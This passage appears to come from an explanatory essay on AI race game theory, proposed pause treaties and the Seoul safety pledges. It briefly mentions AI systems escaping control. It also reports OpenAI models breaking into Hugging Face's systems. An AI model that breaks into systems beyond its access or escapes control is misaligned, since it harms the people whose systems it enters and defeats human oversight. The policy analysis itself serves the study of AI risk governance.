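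At *C* = 10 a country should pause even if its rival races, since pausing alone is worthwhile once *C* exceeds about 8.9. That threshold is high because pausing alone lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. The rival will probably still win, and its system may escape control. The selfish reason for restraint is therefore much stronger when both countries restrain themselves.

The laggard is harder to persuade to pause. If the frontrunner would win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it should match the laggard's pause once *C* passes 0.4. The laggard should match the frontrunner's pause only once *C* passes 2.8, since it has little to lose by gambling. With a still larger lead, the frontrunner may pause alone while the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

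### When one side is less worried

Roussel and colleagues assume both countries know *C*. They expect that differing beliefs would matter but leave that to later work. Their formulas can still give a rough idea if each side uses its own estimate. Suppose two evenly matched countries know each other's views, and A puts *C* at 4 while B puts it at 1. B will race whatever A does. A knows this and races too, because its payoff is −0.18 if it races and −0.31 if it pauses alone. A would gladly have joined a pause, but B's low estimate is enough to prevent one. If A's estimate were 10 instead, A would pause alone, and B would have an 82% chance of winning.

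A worried country may therefore achieve more by changing its rival's mind than by stopping alone. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States could influence China a great deal by honestly showing it what American researchers observe, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Center for American Progress also wants American companies to publish their research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing, because an accident with a Chinese model would hurt Americans too. Sharing research this way resembles Germany's solar subsidies, which helped other countries without requiring them to promise anything. The drawback is that making the race safer also makes countries more tempted to race.

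The paper has weaker evidence for its conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in November 2023. One of their examples is President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump rescinded as one of his first acts on returning to office. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

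The model also understates what countries would lose by pausing. In the model, when both countries pause, one of them still wins the full prize, with no delay and no danger. That fits slow, careful development better than a moratorium that might last decades. A government that expects AI to cure diseases or make its people rich would lose something by waiting, so it would need a higher *C* to agree.

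### Does the prize make waiting irrational?

The opposing argument is that no country can accept losing the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, quotes Hunter Ash's version of it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Officials might accept a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid losing, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red". In the model, a country that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe has a *C* of 0 when *W* is 1, and races whatever its rival does.

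Even that country would do better if both paused, with an average result of 0.50 against 0.43 if both race. The size of the prize is therefore a good reason not to pause alone, but a weak reason to refuse a joint pause that each side can check. Checks matter because they reduce what a country can expect to gain by cheating. At *C* = 1, a country gains 0.07 by racing while its rival pauses, but if the rival notices early enough to race too, the cheating country ends up with 0.28 instead of 0.50.

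Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a subtler case for racing in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety when the dangerous moment comes, and can negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on China not attacking before the Americans win, and on an American government that would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could start one.

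Others think the prize is too small to justify the risk. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line and that rivals soon catch up with the leader. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, countries that are level should answer a pause with a pause when *C* is above 0.8, instead of 1.6. If *W* is below about 0.4, they should do so even when *C* is 0.

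Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. This is the weakest part of their case, because DeepSeek's quick recovery is weak evidence about a race in which the leader's AI does the research. But people who believe in an overwhelming prize have a problem too, because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, if ASI would give one country a decisive military advantage, racing for it could provoke a war between great powers.

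### Two designs for a treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty, with the United States and China in charge. Finke focuses on how such a treaty should end, and assumes that China and all NATO members have signed a limit on the computing power used to train an AI.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply, and when | All members, under the same limits; inspectors start with the largest groups of chips | China and NATO members, from the start |
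| If a country stays out | No AI chips, then sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Pressure to join; members may leave if an outsider threatens to catch up |
| How a member leaves | 12 months' notice, during which it gives up or disables its large groups of chips | Four months' notice |
| How long the limits last | Indefinitely, unless the United States and China agree to change them | Five years, with a possible extension of two |

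The Scher draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered, with just over 16, after about two years. Because the rules depend on the size of the training run and the number of chips, nobody has to decide which countries belong on a list. South Korea could stay off Annex I however rich it grew, but under this draft a company in any member country would come under the rules as soon as it had enough chips.

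The United States and China would take on their limits together, so neither would have to go first. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to that point, which begins with joint declarations and chip tracking, then moves to notice of large training runs, and finally to tested inspections and binding limits. Each side would get some evidence about the other before giving anything up, but the process might use up most of the time available.

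If either the United States or China stayed out, the draft agreement would achieve very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs, could put pressure on a smaller country. It would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. The threat of military strikes would be even less effective against a nuclear power.

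The exit terms have a similar weakness, because a government that leaves in order to build ASI is the least likely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

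Finke wants an easier exit in case a country outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips, because members would then need to restart in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He also thinks a treaty that leaves governments little freedom would attract fewer of them or tempt them to cheat.

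Finke's five-year term may cause more trouble than the exit clause. A new organisation would spend those years working out when it would be safe to relax the limits, and members would then have to agree to its conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country that wanted to race would have a good reason to block agreement and wait. Finke recognises that companies might also spend the five years preparing for the treaty to end.

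The two designs give opposite results when the members deadlock. Under the Scher draft the limits continue, since any change needs the consent of both the United States and China. This favours the country that fears AI more, but the other would have to accept a limit with no end date that it could not lift without its rival's consent. Governments would probably find Finke's version easier to sign, but also easier to escape.

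### Would Paris-style pledges work?

AI companies have already tried something like pledge and review. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold. There was no penalty for breaking these promises.

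By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, according to METR, a research group that tests AI models. Elon Musk's company xAI had produced only a draft, and none of the three Chinese signatories was among the 12. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not prompt them. It may have prompted some of the other nine, since most published close to the deadline.

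Publishing a policy was easier than acting on it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it promised at Seoul. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in mid-2025 for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five an F. All of them except DeepSeek had signed at Seoul. The institute grades strictly and has a cause to promote, and it was not grading compliance with the Seoul promises. Even so, these companies were not well prepared.

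The Paris Agreement benefited greatly from including nearly every country, because each tonne cut helps no matter who else pollutes. If four of five equal emitters cut their emissions by 90% and the fifth cuts nothing, the total still falls by 72%. Wide participation is a less dependable protection in AI, where one developer could cause a catastrophe alone. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

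How much the other developers' caution helps depends on where the risk comes from. In the table, five developers have independent risks, and four of them cut their risk by nine-tenths while the fifth changes nothing. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Chance of catastrophe before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer starts with a 3% risk | 14% | 4% |
| Four start with a 1% risk, the fifth with 15% | 18% | 15% |

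Voluntary pledges would help a lot in the first case and very little in the second. The second case may be closer to reality, because the companies most eager to promise restraint are probably already the more careful ones. Pledges could make matters worse if they slowed the careful companies and let a reckless one take the lead.

An AI agreement may do better to copy the Paris Agreement's binding duty to report. Each country could set its own limits on AI but would have to report large training runs, serious accidents and the location of its data centres. These reports would help each side judge whether the other was racing, and both could start filing them on the same day. But under Paris, countries make new pledges only every five years. New AI models come out about every four months, so companies would release some 15 generations between pledges.
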